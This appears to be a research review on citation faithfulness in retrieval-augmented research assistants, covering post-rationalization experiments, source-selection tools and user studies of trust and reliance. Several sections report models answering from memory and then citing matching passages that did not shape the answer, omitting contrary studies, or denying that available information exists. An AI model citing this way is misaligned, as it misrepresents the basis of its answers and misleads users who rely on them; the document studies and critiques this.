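In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested readers' natural assumption that if a cited passage contains a claim, the model took the claim from that passage. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

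Some systems fail the causal condition by design, because they write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. If the answer is that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a search will find plenty of passages that would be correct citations, but none of them can have influenced the answer. A model that cites as it writes can do much the same thing by answering from memory and then picking a passage with matching words. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

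They tested for it in Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The procedure had four steps:

1. Command-R+ answered a question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
2. The researchers copied the words "Carl Weathers" onto the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that statement.
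3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the same statement.

In this case the altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command-R+ cited it alongside the two original passages.

| Passage that received the copied words | New answers that repeated the statement | Of these, cited the altered passage |
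|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The researchers left out cases in which the new answer did not repeat the original statement. Counting those as negative results would lower the share of citations that followed a few pasted words from 57% to 39% (273 of 702), which is still large.

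Wallat and colleagues tested whether the pasted words had turned the passage into real evidence by giving the model only the altered passage and asking again. The model reproduced the statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when it had the sources it originally cited. Most altered passages therefore seem not to have contained enough information for the answer. The test is less decisive than it could have been, because the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even from the original sources.

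A later replication found a smaller effect. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and copied four words from its answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited. The model then cited that passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. The citation format may explain part of the difference from the earlier 57%. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source, whereas Command-R+ could cite both.

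Khan and Bhuyan also reran the questions without the copied words, a control that the original study lacked. When they added the copied words to a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the new answer cited that passage anywhere in its text 79–90% of the time. Without the copied words, it did so 100% of the time, so the high rate came from how they had selected the passages. When they counted only citations attached to the copied statement, as Wallat and colleagues did, the effect was 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

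Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on web text. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

More charitably, all these results could reflect models following instructions. A model told to cite its sources may be doing so when it cites a passage that contains the words "Carl Weathers". Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. However, evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Citation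 depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. Strengthening the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

All three models are small or old by 2026 standards, and most of the questions were simple factual ones. It is still unclear whether the strongest current models post-rationalize less, or whether they do so when summarising research.

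### Does it matter if the passage is right?

For a single claim, it arguably doesn't matter whether the model took the claim from the paper it cites. A scientist who opens the paper and finds that it supports weekly trapping has good grounds for the claim either way. People also write sentences from memory and look for a reference afterwards, and reviewers judge the result by whether the reference supports the sentence.

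But users also draw conclusions about the system. Someone who checks ten citations and finds them all sound may conclude that the assistant reads the papers and reports what is in them. That would be a reason to trust it on a question where the papers are newer than its training data, or where a group's unpublished results contradict the textbooks. If the assistant actually answered from memory and then looked for matching passages, its good record came from questions on which memory and the literature agreed, and it could fail where they differ, which is where a scientist most needs the literature.

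This argument has limits. Ten sound citations are still fair evidence that citations on similar questions will be sound, however the assistant produced them, and a user who checks every citation doesn't need to predict whether the next will be sound. The *yourself* example also shows that a model can answer correctly from memory when retrieval fails. Wallat and colleagues did not test how unfaithful citations affect users, and they call for studies that do. Support matters most for accepting a claim the user has checked, while faithfulness matters more as users rely on the assistant for claims they haven't checked, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question.

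Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite that memory as its source, much as Asta does with its "LLM Memory" label. The label helps only if the model applies it accurately, which can't be established by checking whether a cited source supports the answer. Removing the cited source and asking the question again would test this more directly.

### Evidence the answer leaves out

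Citation audits usually start from the sentences in an answer, so they can't detect what it leaves out. A report that cites five favourable trials accurately and omits three unfavourable ones would have perfect citation recall. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research assistants should link each key claim to its evidence in a way that exposes contradictions. That would help reveal conflicts among the papers an assistant has found, but not a contrary study that its search missed.

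The AquiLLM evaluation came closer to measuring omissions because the astronomers had agreed on reference answers beforehand. They reported that selective omission was common in comparisons, and that the system sometimes answered that it could not find information that was in its collection. The raters could know what was missing because the collection had only 31 documents, but a scientist asking about an unfamiliar field usually can't tell what an answer has left out.

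To measure omission at a larger scale, researchers could take questions on which a careful review has already identified conflicting studies and count how many of those studies each answer mentions. They would also need to check whether the cited sources support the answer, because fewer omissions can come with weaker support. Elicit reports that its highest effort level is better at finding contrary studies, but in the tests by Onweller and colleagues, deeper searches produced citations that were less likely to support the claim.

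## Systems that let users choose sources and settings

Some assistants let users pin or remove source documents and change generation settings such as the temperature and the number of passages. A scientist can use these controls to include a trial the assistant missed or remove a retracted one. The controls can change an answer, but it is still unclear whether they help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

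### What pinning and removal change

A language model generates its answer from a block of text, called the context, that contains its instructions, the question and the selected passages. Pinning and removal change the context, but not the model itself.

Suppose an assistant has room for four passages. If the user pins a document whose best passage ranks ninth, that passage replaces the fourth-ranked one, possibly without any notice on the screen. Pinning a whole paper can displace far more. At the usual estimate of three words to four tokens, a paper of 8,000 words takes up about 10,700 tokens, as much as 22 of Asta's longest passages. An assistant with room for 50 such passages would have to drop nearly half of them.

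When a user removes a passage, the system may replace it with the next one in the ranking or leave its place empty. *RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) describes a tool that leaves out the documents a user switches off, runs the question again and shows the old and new answers side by side. In one demonstration, the first answer gave Everest as the tallest mountain but included a claim that Mount McKinley might be taller, at 32,000 feet from its base, which is far too high. With one of the two documents removed, the new answer mentioned only Everest.

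Users need to see the passages a system has dropped before they can restore them. For *FootprintRAG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight experienced researchers, who noted that ranking cutoffs can hide useful evidence, especially when a topic crosses disciplines and the terminology varies. The system therefore shows its candidate passages before it writes anything. It displays passages that the search found but the ranking dropped in grey, next to suggestions from the rest of the collection.

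FootprintRAG scores each suggestion on its similarity to passages already rated useful, its relevance to the question and the diversity of sources. The diversity term is 1 ÷ (1 + n), where n is the number of passages the user already has from the same paper. The term is 1 if the user has none and 0.25 if they have three. The formula has no term for disagreement, so a study gets no extra credit for contrary findings.

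Even after a retracted paper is removed from the context, a model may repeat its finding, either because it learned the finding in training or because a review article still in the collection reports it. When Wang and colleagues asked their model why pigs fly, part of the answer appeared to have no basis in any retrieved document. They inferred this from the model's attention scores, which indicate how heavily it weighted each piece of its context but are only a rough guide to where a phrase came from.

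The model's instructions also affect how much it draws on its training data. Ng, Miyashita and colleagues (*SimplyRetrieve*, 2023) asked a model where their employer, the chip maker Kioxia, has its factories. When instructed to answer with the retrieved text, the model correctly named two Japanese cities. When told that it "may use" the text, it added Thailand, Malaysia, China and the United States. With retrieval switched off, it invented a different set of factories, including some that made Blu-ray discs. A user who removes every relevant source may also get a confident answer from the training data when a refusal would have been more useful.

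### Removal as a test of dependence

Removing sources can also show which ones an answer depends on. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGE, a tool that looks for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the answer. This is relevant to citation faithfulness, because a source that made no difference to the answer may have been added only to make it look supported.

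An assistant might have four passages on how often to trap mosquitoes for dengue surveillance. Passages A and B come from separate trials that support weekly trapping. Passage C comes from a trial in which weekly trapping missed early outbreaks, and the passage recommends trapping twice a week. Passage D is about the price of traps.

| Passages in the context | Answer |
|---|---|
| All four | Weekly |
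| Any three | Weekly |
| C and D | Twice a week |
| C alone | Twice a week |
| None | Weekly |

RAGE would first remove one passage at a time, and the answer would not change. It would then remove passages in pairs, and the answer would change when both A and B were removed. A user who had removed only A might have concluded that A was irrelevant, even though either A or B alone was enough to keep the answer at "weekly".

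In the last row, however, the model recommends weekly trapping even with no sources, so A or B was necessary only to offset C. RAGE can reveal this by searching in reverse. It starts from an empty context and looks for the smallest set of sources that changes the answer, which here would be C.

Four passages allow 16 combinations, ten allow 1,024, and 50 allow more than a thousand trillion. RAGE therefore tests small combinations first and, within each size, starts with the passages that seem most relevant. It stops when the answer changes or when it reaches a limit on the number of tests. If it reaches the limit first, an untested combination may still change the answer.

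RAGE can also reorder the sources. Rorseth and colleagues asked the model which of three tennis champions was best and gave it documents that ranked them in different ways. The model's answer was Roger Federer when a table of match wins came first, and Novak Djokovic when the same table came second. A system that always puts pinned documents at the top could therefore give them more influence than the user intended.

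These tests show what an answer depends on, but not whether it is true. In another example, the model correctly named Coco Gauff as the latest US Open champion when the newest document came last. When that document was moved towards the middle, the model named the previous year's winner. Both answers depended on real documents, but the second relied on one that was out of date.

RAGE compares answers word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. That works for an answer like "weekly", but two long reports will almost always differ somewhere. Users who try the test by hand should first run the unchanged question several times to see how much the answer varies anyway. They also need to know whether the software replaces a removed passage, because the new passage could be what changed the answer.

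### Temperature, passage counts and filters

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

**Probability of token i = exp(sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ ÷ T)**

Here sᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, "weekly", "daily" and "monthly", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

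| Temperature | "Weekly" | "Daily" | "Monthly" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 39% |

A lower temperature makes the answer more repeatable, but more accurate only if the top-scoring option is right. If the right answer is "daily", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the chance of getting it. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the top-scoring token every time, so the model would answer "weekly" in every run. Ng and colleagues had set the temperature to 0 when their model invented the Kioxia factories.

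Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, not whether they are correct, so a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently. Rerunning a question at a low temperature is therefore a poor check on the answer. At a higher temperature, disagreement between runs can at least show that the model gave no single answer a clearly higher probability than the others.

An assistant can let users adjust the temperature only if its model accepts that setting. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 in o1-preview, the reasoning model it released in 2024, so a temperature slider can stop working when developers switch to a new model. Laboratories that run open models on their own computers don't depend on a provider for this setting.

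The number of passages and the strictness of filtering have a more direct effect on the evidence. Besrour, He and colleagues (2025), in *SQuAI*, describe a system that searches 2.3 million papers, splits a question into parts and retrieves between three and ten papers for each part. A model then judges whether each paper is relevant. The relevance score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to "No". SQuAI keeps a paper if:

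**Relevance score ≥ average score − n × standard deviation**

The value of n sets how strict the filter is, and the recommended value is 0.5. Suppose the four dengue passages come from four papers with scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. With n at 0.5, the cutoff is about 1.2, and only A and B pass. With n at 1, the cutoff falls to about 0.4, and C also passes. The recommended setting would therefore discard C, the one contrary trial, even though the model gave it a 73% chance of being relevant.

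The cutoff also depends on the other papers' scores. If every score were five points lower, the same two papers would pass at the recommended setting, even though the model's scores would now mark all four as probably irrelevant. Few users would guess either effect from a slider labelled "strictness".

In tests by Besrour and colleagues, the model's answers addressed the question better when it was given full papers instead of abstracts, but they used the evidence less effectively. The researchers' explanation is that too much information can overwhelm the model.

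### What developers have tested

Some platforms let users control more than a single answer. *TIB AIssistant* (Oelen and Auer, 2025) presents a research platform from Germany's TIB library in which users choose the papers for a bibliography and decide which tools and stored data each assistant may use. Users can export their work with a record of where it came from. *Towards AI-Supported Research* (Auer, Oelen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that such records include the model version, prompts and tools, and accompany the published paper. *LLMs as reflective information retrieval partners for academic knowledge work* (Brasil, 2025) presents a prototype that works from a researcher's own collection in Zotero, a reference manager.

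Developers have evaluated these systems in very different ways:

| System | What users can change | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| RAGViz | Which documents the model reads, and how many | Response times for 50 questions |
| RAGE | Combination and order of sources | Worked examples |
| SimplyRetrieve | Document collections, prompts and share of retrieved text used | Example answers and a 10-question test |
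| SQuAI | Model, search method and filter strictness | A language model's scores on 1,478 questions |
| FootprintRAG | Passages, before the system writes | Case studies, plus ratings, logs and interviews from 10 users |
| TIB AIssistant | Papers, tools and stored data | Left to future work |
| Brasil's prototype | The researcher's own collection | Eight researchers thinking aloud |

The technical tests compare whole systems under settings that the developers chose. SQuAI's average score on three measures was up to 12% higher than a standard RAG system's, which is a good reason to prefer its design. But that test can't show whether a scientist who adjusts the filter gets a better or worse answer.

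FootprintRAG comes closest to testing the controls on their intended users. Ten graduate students and early-career researchers spent 35 minutes with a collection of 16 papers and wrote a summary about genome visualisation. On average, each removed 10.6 passages that the system had ranked highly and added 14.5 others. Nine strongly agreed that confirming the evidence first had increased their trust in the summary (average rating 4.9 out of 5).

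The participants used the controls and liked them. However, Liu and colleagues don't report whether the summaries were accurate, and they had no comparison group without the controls. People may also trust a summary more just because they spent half an hour working on it. The 4.9 rating is evidence of higher trust, but participants could have given the same rating even if the summaries had got worse.

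No controlled study appears to have tested whether letting users pin sources, remove them or see the settings improves appropriate reliance. *Trust Me on This* (2026) is a controlled experiment, but it studies the explanations that accompany RAG answers rather than control over the sources. *RAG Without the Lag* (2025) observed 12 developers as they adjusted a question-answering system for hospital documents, and it deliberately focused on qualitative findings. In *RAGTrace* (2025), some participants wanted more automation, while others feared it would hide useful details of the retrieval.

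Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, describe BLAZE, a system that keeps literature records and a log of human approvals for later audit. They state that their completed cases don't establish general gains in reliability. They plan a randomised trial of whether AI feedback helps 50 students detect major problems, but it won't test whether choosing sources helps.

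An experiment on letting users choose sources would be harder to run than one on source display, because users who remove different papers get different answers. Researchers would have to measure whether the controls made the answers more accurate and whether users became better at judging them. They could also give a third group controls that did nothing, to find out how much of any change in reliance comes from feeling in control.

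### Control may raise reliance whatever the accuracy

Research on forecasting suggests that people are much more willing to use a model when they feel they have some control over its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could stake their bonus on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule half of them.

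A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 5 or 10 points, and almost as high, at 68%, when the limit was 2 points.

This extra reliance improved accuracy because the model generally predicted better than the participants did. People with some control made smaller errors because more of them chose the model, not because they were better forecasters. The experiments didn't include a model that was worse than its users, so they don't show whether control would have increased reliance on a bad model just as much.

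If source controls made users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, the effect on users' decisions would depend on how often the research assistant is right. Suppose it gives 70 right answers in 100, and source controls raise acceptance from 50% to 75% for right and wrong answers alike. Correct decisions, which are right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, rise from 50 to 60, but accepted wrong answers also rise from 15 to 22.5. On a harder topic where only 40 answers in 100 are right, the same change lowers correct decisions from 50 to 45.

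Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test with 157 students in Germany, who could use their own share-price forecasts or a computer's. Among students who had no control over the computer, 44% chose it, compared with 69% of those who could adjust its forecasts slightly. A third group could instead change how much weight the computer gave to market sentiment, one of its four inputs, and 58% of them chose the computer.

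Choosing sources is more like changing an input than adjusting a forecast, so the third group is the most relevant here. Its 14-point increase could easily be due to chance. With about 50 students per group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 33. The difference between the two kinds of control could also be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether control over inputs has a weaker effect.

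Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future work might give users only the illusion of control, which could lead them to use the computer more without letting them make its forecasts worse. That makes some sense when the computer is known to forecast better than its users. In a research assistant, a control that does nothing could lead users to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, because it doesn't help them tell the two apart.

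### Removing the evidence one disagrees with

Real controls can also make an answer look like independent confirmation when the user has removed opposing sources. Suppose a scientist already favours weekly trapping and removes passage C, the only source that disagrees, because the trial looks weak. The assistant then recommends weekly trapping and cites A and B. Both citations are genuine and support the claim, so the answer would pass a citation audit.

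If users habitually removed sources in this way, citations would become less informative, because they would see supporting citations for their mistaken beliefs almost as often as for their correct ones.

A case study of FootprintRAG shows how much source selection can change an answer. Its developers were exploring research on visualisation with language models and noticed that several searches had converged on one benchmark. They cut back the passages about it, added others about misleading charts and failed code, and searched again. The new summary focused on reliability instead of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues consider the second version broader, and it may well be better, but nobody unaware of their aims compared the two.

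The case for letting experts choose sources is still strong. A specialist may know that a trial has been retracted, that a newer guideline has replaced an old one, or that a passage matches the question's wording but concerns a different mosquito species. The assistant's ranking already excludes most of the literature, often for worse reasons than these. Half of FootprintRAG's users reported that the retrieved passages mixed useful evidence with background, repetition or weakly related text, and that revising the selection helped them remove the less useful text.

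Removing a source is easier to defend when the paper has been retracted than when someone considers it weak. Anyone can check for a retraction, whatever the paper concludes. Calling a study weak takes more judgement, and people may judge a study more harshly when they dislike its result. Experts also lose much of their advantage in judging studies outside their own specialty.

Designers could keep the benefit and reduce the risk by recording each removed paper with the user's reason, and by showing the answer with and without that paper, as RAGViz does. In the dengue example, both answers would include the recommendation to trap weekly, but only the answer that used passage C could include the warning that weekly trapping had missed early outbreaks.

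## Experiments on showing sources to general readers

Several groups have run controlled experiments on showing sources to users, but nobody appears to have tested whether letting users choose the sources improves reliance. The participants were mostly members of the public who did the task online for a few dollars. Most of the experiments measured trust. Only a few included answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, and even fewer recorded whether participants accepted those answers.

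### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group, shown as numbers in brackets. Some people got citations to web pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got pages picked at random from other people's questions. GPT-4 wrote each answer before the search ran, so none of the citations could have been faithful, though the pages from the search were at least likely to be on topic.

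People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small. The reported test statistic implies that the number of citations accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The test seems to have treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but the reason is unclear. They could see a citation's web address only by resting the mouse pointer on its number, and they did this for just 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). In the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same. Some of the 42% of participants who checked at least once may have found an irrelevant link and then rated later answers lower too, or the groups may have differed by chance.

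Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. However, the main text directly compares uncited answers only with answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people check citations, but irrelevant ones seem to stop raising trust when they do.

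Checking was also associated with lower trust. The researchers expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But people may have checked because they already had doubts, or checking may have caused the doubts. Because nobody assessed whether the answers were correct, the study can't show whether people gave lower trust ratings to the wrong answers.

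Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test. They showed US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on public issues, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group of 785 saw clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. References raised both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend. The increase was no smaller when the researchers put in a broken, invalid or invented reference.

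That last finding is weaker than it appears. The researchers replaced only one reference per answer, in seven of the nine answers; the other two already contained hallucinated references. People overlooked a single bad reference, but they might have reacted differently if all of them had been bad. The effect of references on trust was also statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. Still, both experiments suggest that citations raise trust a little, largely regardless of their quality.

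The largest experiment found an even smaller effect of showing sources on trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The screenshot included source icons, a mark of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. Source icons did not measurably raise trust compared with a plain answer, and the type of display accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust.

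These participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, even though the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. The screenshots were static, so nobody could open a source, which may be why the icons had so little effect. When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, participants based their trust on that, and the display no longer had an effect.

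### Reliance on right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people responded to right and wrong answers. In their preregistered experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly on their own, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

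People saw Theta's answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. The explanations gave supporting detail, such as population figures, but didn't describe how the model reached its answer. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final accuracy |
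|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and three sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When shown answers without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions whose true answers sound unlikely. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Kim and colleagues do not report the 6-point rise as statistically significant, but they do report a significant difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers. This is the best evidence from general readers that sources can improve reliance, and not just trust. The improvement is modest, since people shown sources alone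 still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

Whether to show an explanation with the sources depends on how accurate the assistant is. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people accept answers at the rates in the table. If the assistant showed the sources without the explanation, then out of every 100 answers, readers would accept about one fewer wrong answer but reject about six more right ones. This is only a rough guide, because the acceptance rates would probably change with a more accurate assistant.

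A literature summary is mostly explanation, so a research assistant can't really leave the explanation out. The relevant comparison for it is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, while acceptance of right answers stayed about the same (78.2% and 79.9%).

Sources also made people more confident, including when their answers were wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' confidence in their own final answer averaged 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, even though 68% of the final answers given with sources were wrong. Detecting both the improvement in people's decisions and their unwarranted confidence required measuring decisions and confidence separately.

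Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. By contrast, about 95% of the 1,000 US AI users in a separate survey by Warren and colleagues said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time and reached the right one 37.0% of the time. People who had sources but didn't click were right 24.2% of the time, and people with no sources were right 19.5% of the time. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may come from more careful people clicking more.

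The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and most were accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources. Readers can't catch an error this way when it came from the source itself, and they are less likely to catch it when the cited page is merely on topic, as many were in the audit by Onweller and colleagues. Another 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources, but the researchers had withheld sources at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

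Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the answer to the two-thirds question was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted wrong answers with inconsistent explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent ones. Part of the difference may come from the questions themselves, because there were only three with inconsistent explanations, and the researchers found them rather than designed them. Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight such contradictions, which seems sensible because the reader would not have to open anything.

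### Where the sources appear on the screen

If most people ignore links, placing sources differently might lead more people to use them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), an audit of 1,517 references in nine conversational AI systems, concludes that current designs often reduce references to static decoration. Two experiments compared four other ways to display sources: a list hidden until the reader opens it, a card that pops up when the reader hovers over a citation, a list in the footer of each answer, and a sidebar that lines up each source with the statement citing it.

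He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested these layouts and a version without sources on 394 people. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested the four layouts on another 372. In both experiments, participants questioned an assistant at least four times and wrote a short essay on a disputed policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Both experiments show what people did with the sources, but they cannot show whether a layout improves calibration, because the policy questions have no agreed right answer.

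| Layout | Hovers over source cards, 2025 | Hovers over source cards, 2026 | Reading sessions, 2026 | Total reading time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

*Average per person. Reading sessions are occasions on which someone opened a source to read it.*

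The footer and the sidebar produced far more hovering, but some of it may have been accidental, because a pointer crossing a screen full of cards will pass over several. Opening a source takes a deliberate click, and people opened the most sources with the collapsible list, which showed the least at first, and the fewest with the hover card. A good preview may satisfy readers who would otherwise have opened the source. This is a problem if the preview leaves out the relevant passage or its qualifications.

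The 2026 experiment required each essay to cite at least four sources, and participants cited about 5.4 on average in every layout. With the hover card, they opened only 1.2 on average, so many must have cited sources they had seen only as a title and a snippet.

He and Liu also had a language model score the 2026 essays for critical thinking. As the assistant gave more citations, essays written with the sidebar scored better at combining sources, compared with those written with the collapsible list. In their statistical model, sidebar essays score 1.53 lower when there are no citations, and each citation shifts the difference by 0.07 in the sidebar's favor, so they score higher beyond about 22 citations. Sessions averaged about 26, so the sidebar's advantage in a typical session was small. The hover card showed a similar pattern for weighing the strength of evidence. However, the researchers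 did not control how many citations people received, and someone who asks broader questions may both get more citations and write a different kind of essay.

The 2025 experiment found the same kind of trade-off in how much people felt they had learned. Compared with showing no sources, the footer and the sidebar made people feel they had learned less when there were few citations and more when there were many. The estimated effect changed from negative to positive at about 24 to 26 citations. If the 2025 sessions had about as many citations as those in 2026, neither layout made much difference in an ordinary session.

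The sidebar was also the only layout that significantly increased people's agreement with the policy they were writing about. Its coefficient of 1.89 multiplies the odds of a larger shift towards agreement by about 6.6, but in a model of this kind that is normally the effect at zero citations, when the sidebar would be empty. He and Liu also estimated that the coefficient changes by −0.06 per citation, so at 26 citations it would be about 0.3 and the multiplier about 1.4. The −0.06 could be due to chance, so the sidebar's persuasive effect in normal use is very uncertain. If the effect is real, whether it helps or harms readers would depend on whether the answer is right.

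Layout had no detectable effect on trust in the 2026 experiment. He and Liu call this a "design safety zone" in which designers can add friction, such as a permanent sidebar, without losing users' trust. That claim is too strong, partly because an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. More importantly, stable trust is not always desirable. If a sidebar makes bad citations easier to spot, trust in badly supported answers should fall.

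### Telling readers what an answer lacks

In all these layouts, readers have to find the problem themselves. *Trust Me on This* tested explanations that point it out. For each of 30 questions, the researchers prepared a better answer, based on relevant passages, and a weaker one, based on narrower passages or on the model's memory alone. Crowd workers said which they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations added and chose again. The explanations were of three kinds:

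- **Source attribution** listed the passages behind the answer, or warned that the answer had no traceable origin.
- **Factual grounding** linked each statement to its passage, or warned that readers could not check the claims against sources.
- **Information coverage** told readers whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic or only one, and named what might be missing.

Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. Explanations of factual grounding moved workers from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons, compared with 23 of 100 for source attribution and 19 of 100 for information coverage. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, and each kind of explanation was tested on different questions.

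This is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. Every explanation was true, and the one attached to the weaker answer described its weakness. A real assistant would have to detect the weakness first, which is especially hard when the weakness is missing evidence. The researchers knew what the weaker answers left out because they had chosen the passages. No group judged the same pair twice without explanations, so some people may have changed their choice because they took the repeated question as a hint to do so. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

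The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, because workers said which answer they trusted more but did not accept or reject either one. The "better" answer was the one with better sources, which was not necessarily the correct one. Even when the weakness was explained to them, workers did not favour the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and several saw no need for sources on matters of opinion. Irons and colleagues directly tested the separate question of whether a copied passage helps more than a model's explanation of it.

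### How scientists might differ

The mere presence of a citation probably raises trust less among scientists than among crowd workers. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust less among people with a college degree than among those without one, and less among people who worked in technology. College graduates and technology workers nevertheless trusted AI search more in general. A college degree is a poor measure of research training, and only about 2% of the sample had a doctorate.

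Scientists also have more reason to check. Ding and colleagues paid each participant $2 and Kim and colleagues paid $3.75, regardless of their answers, so opening sources took time and earned participants nothing. The rate of checking can also vary greatly with the setting. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. These participants checked sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched may explain much of the difference.

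On the other hand, checking is harder for a scientist. A reader can answer the question about Brazil by glancing at a population table, but checking a claim about a clinical trial may require reading the methods section, and Asta's reports contain dozens of citations. Scientists may therefore check a larger share of the claims that matter to them and still leave most citations unopened.

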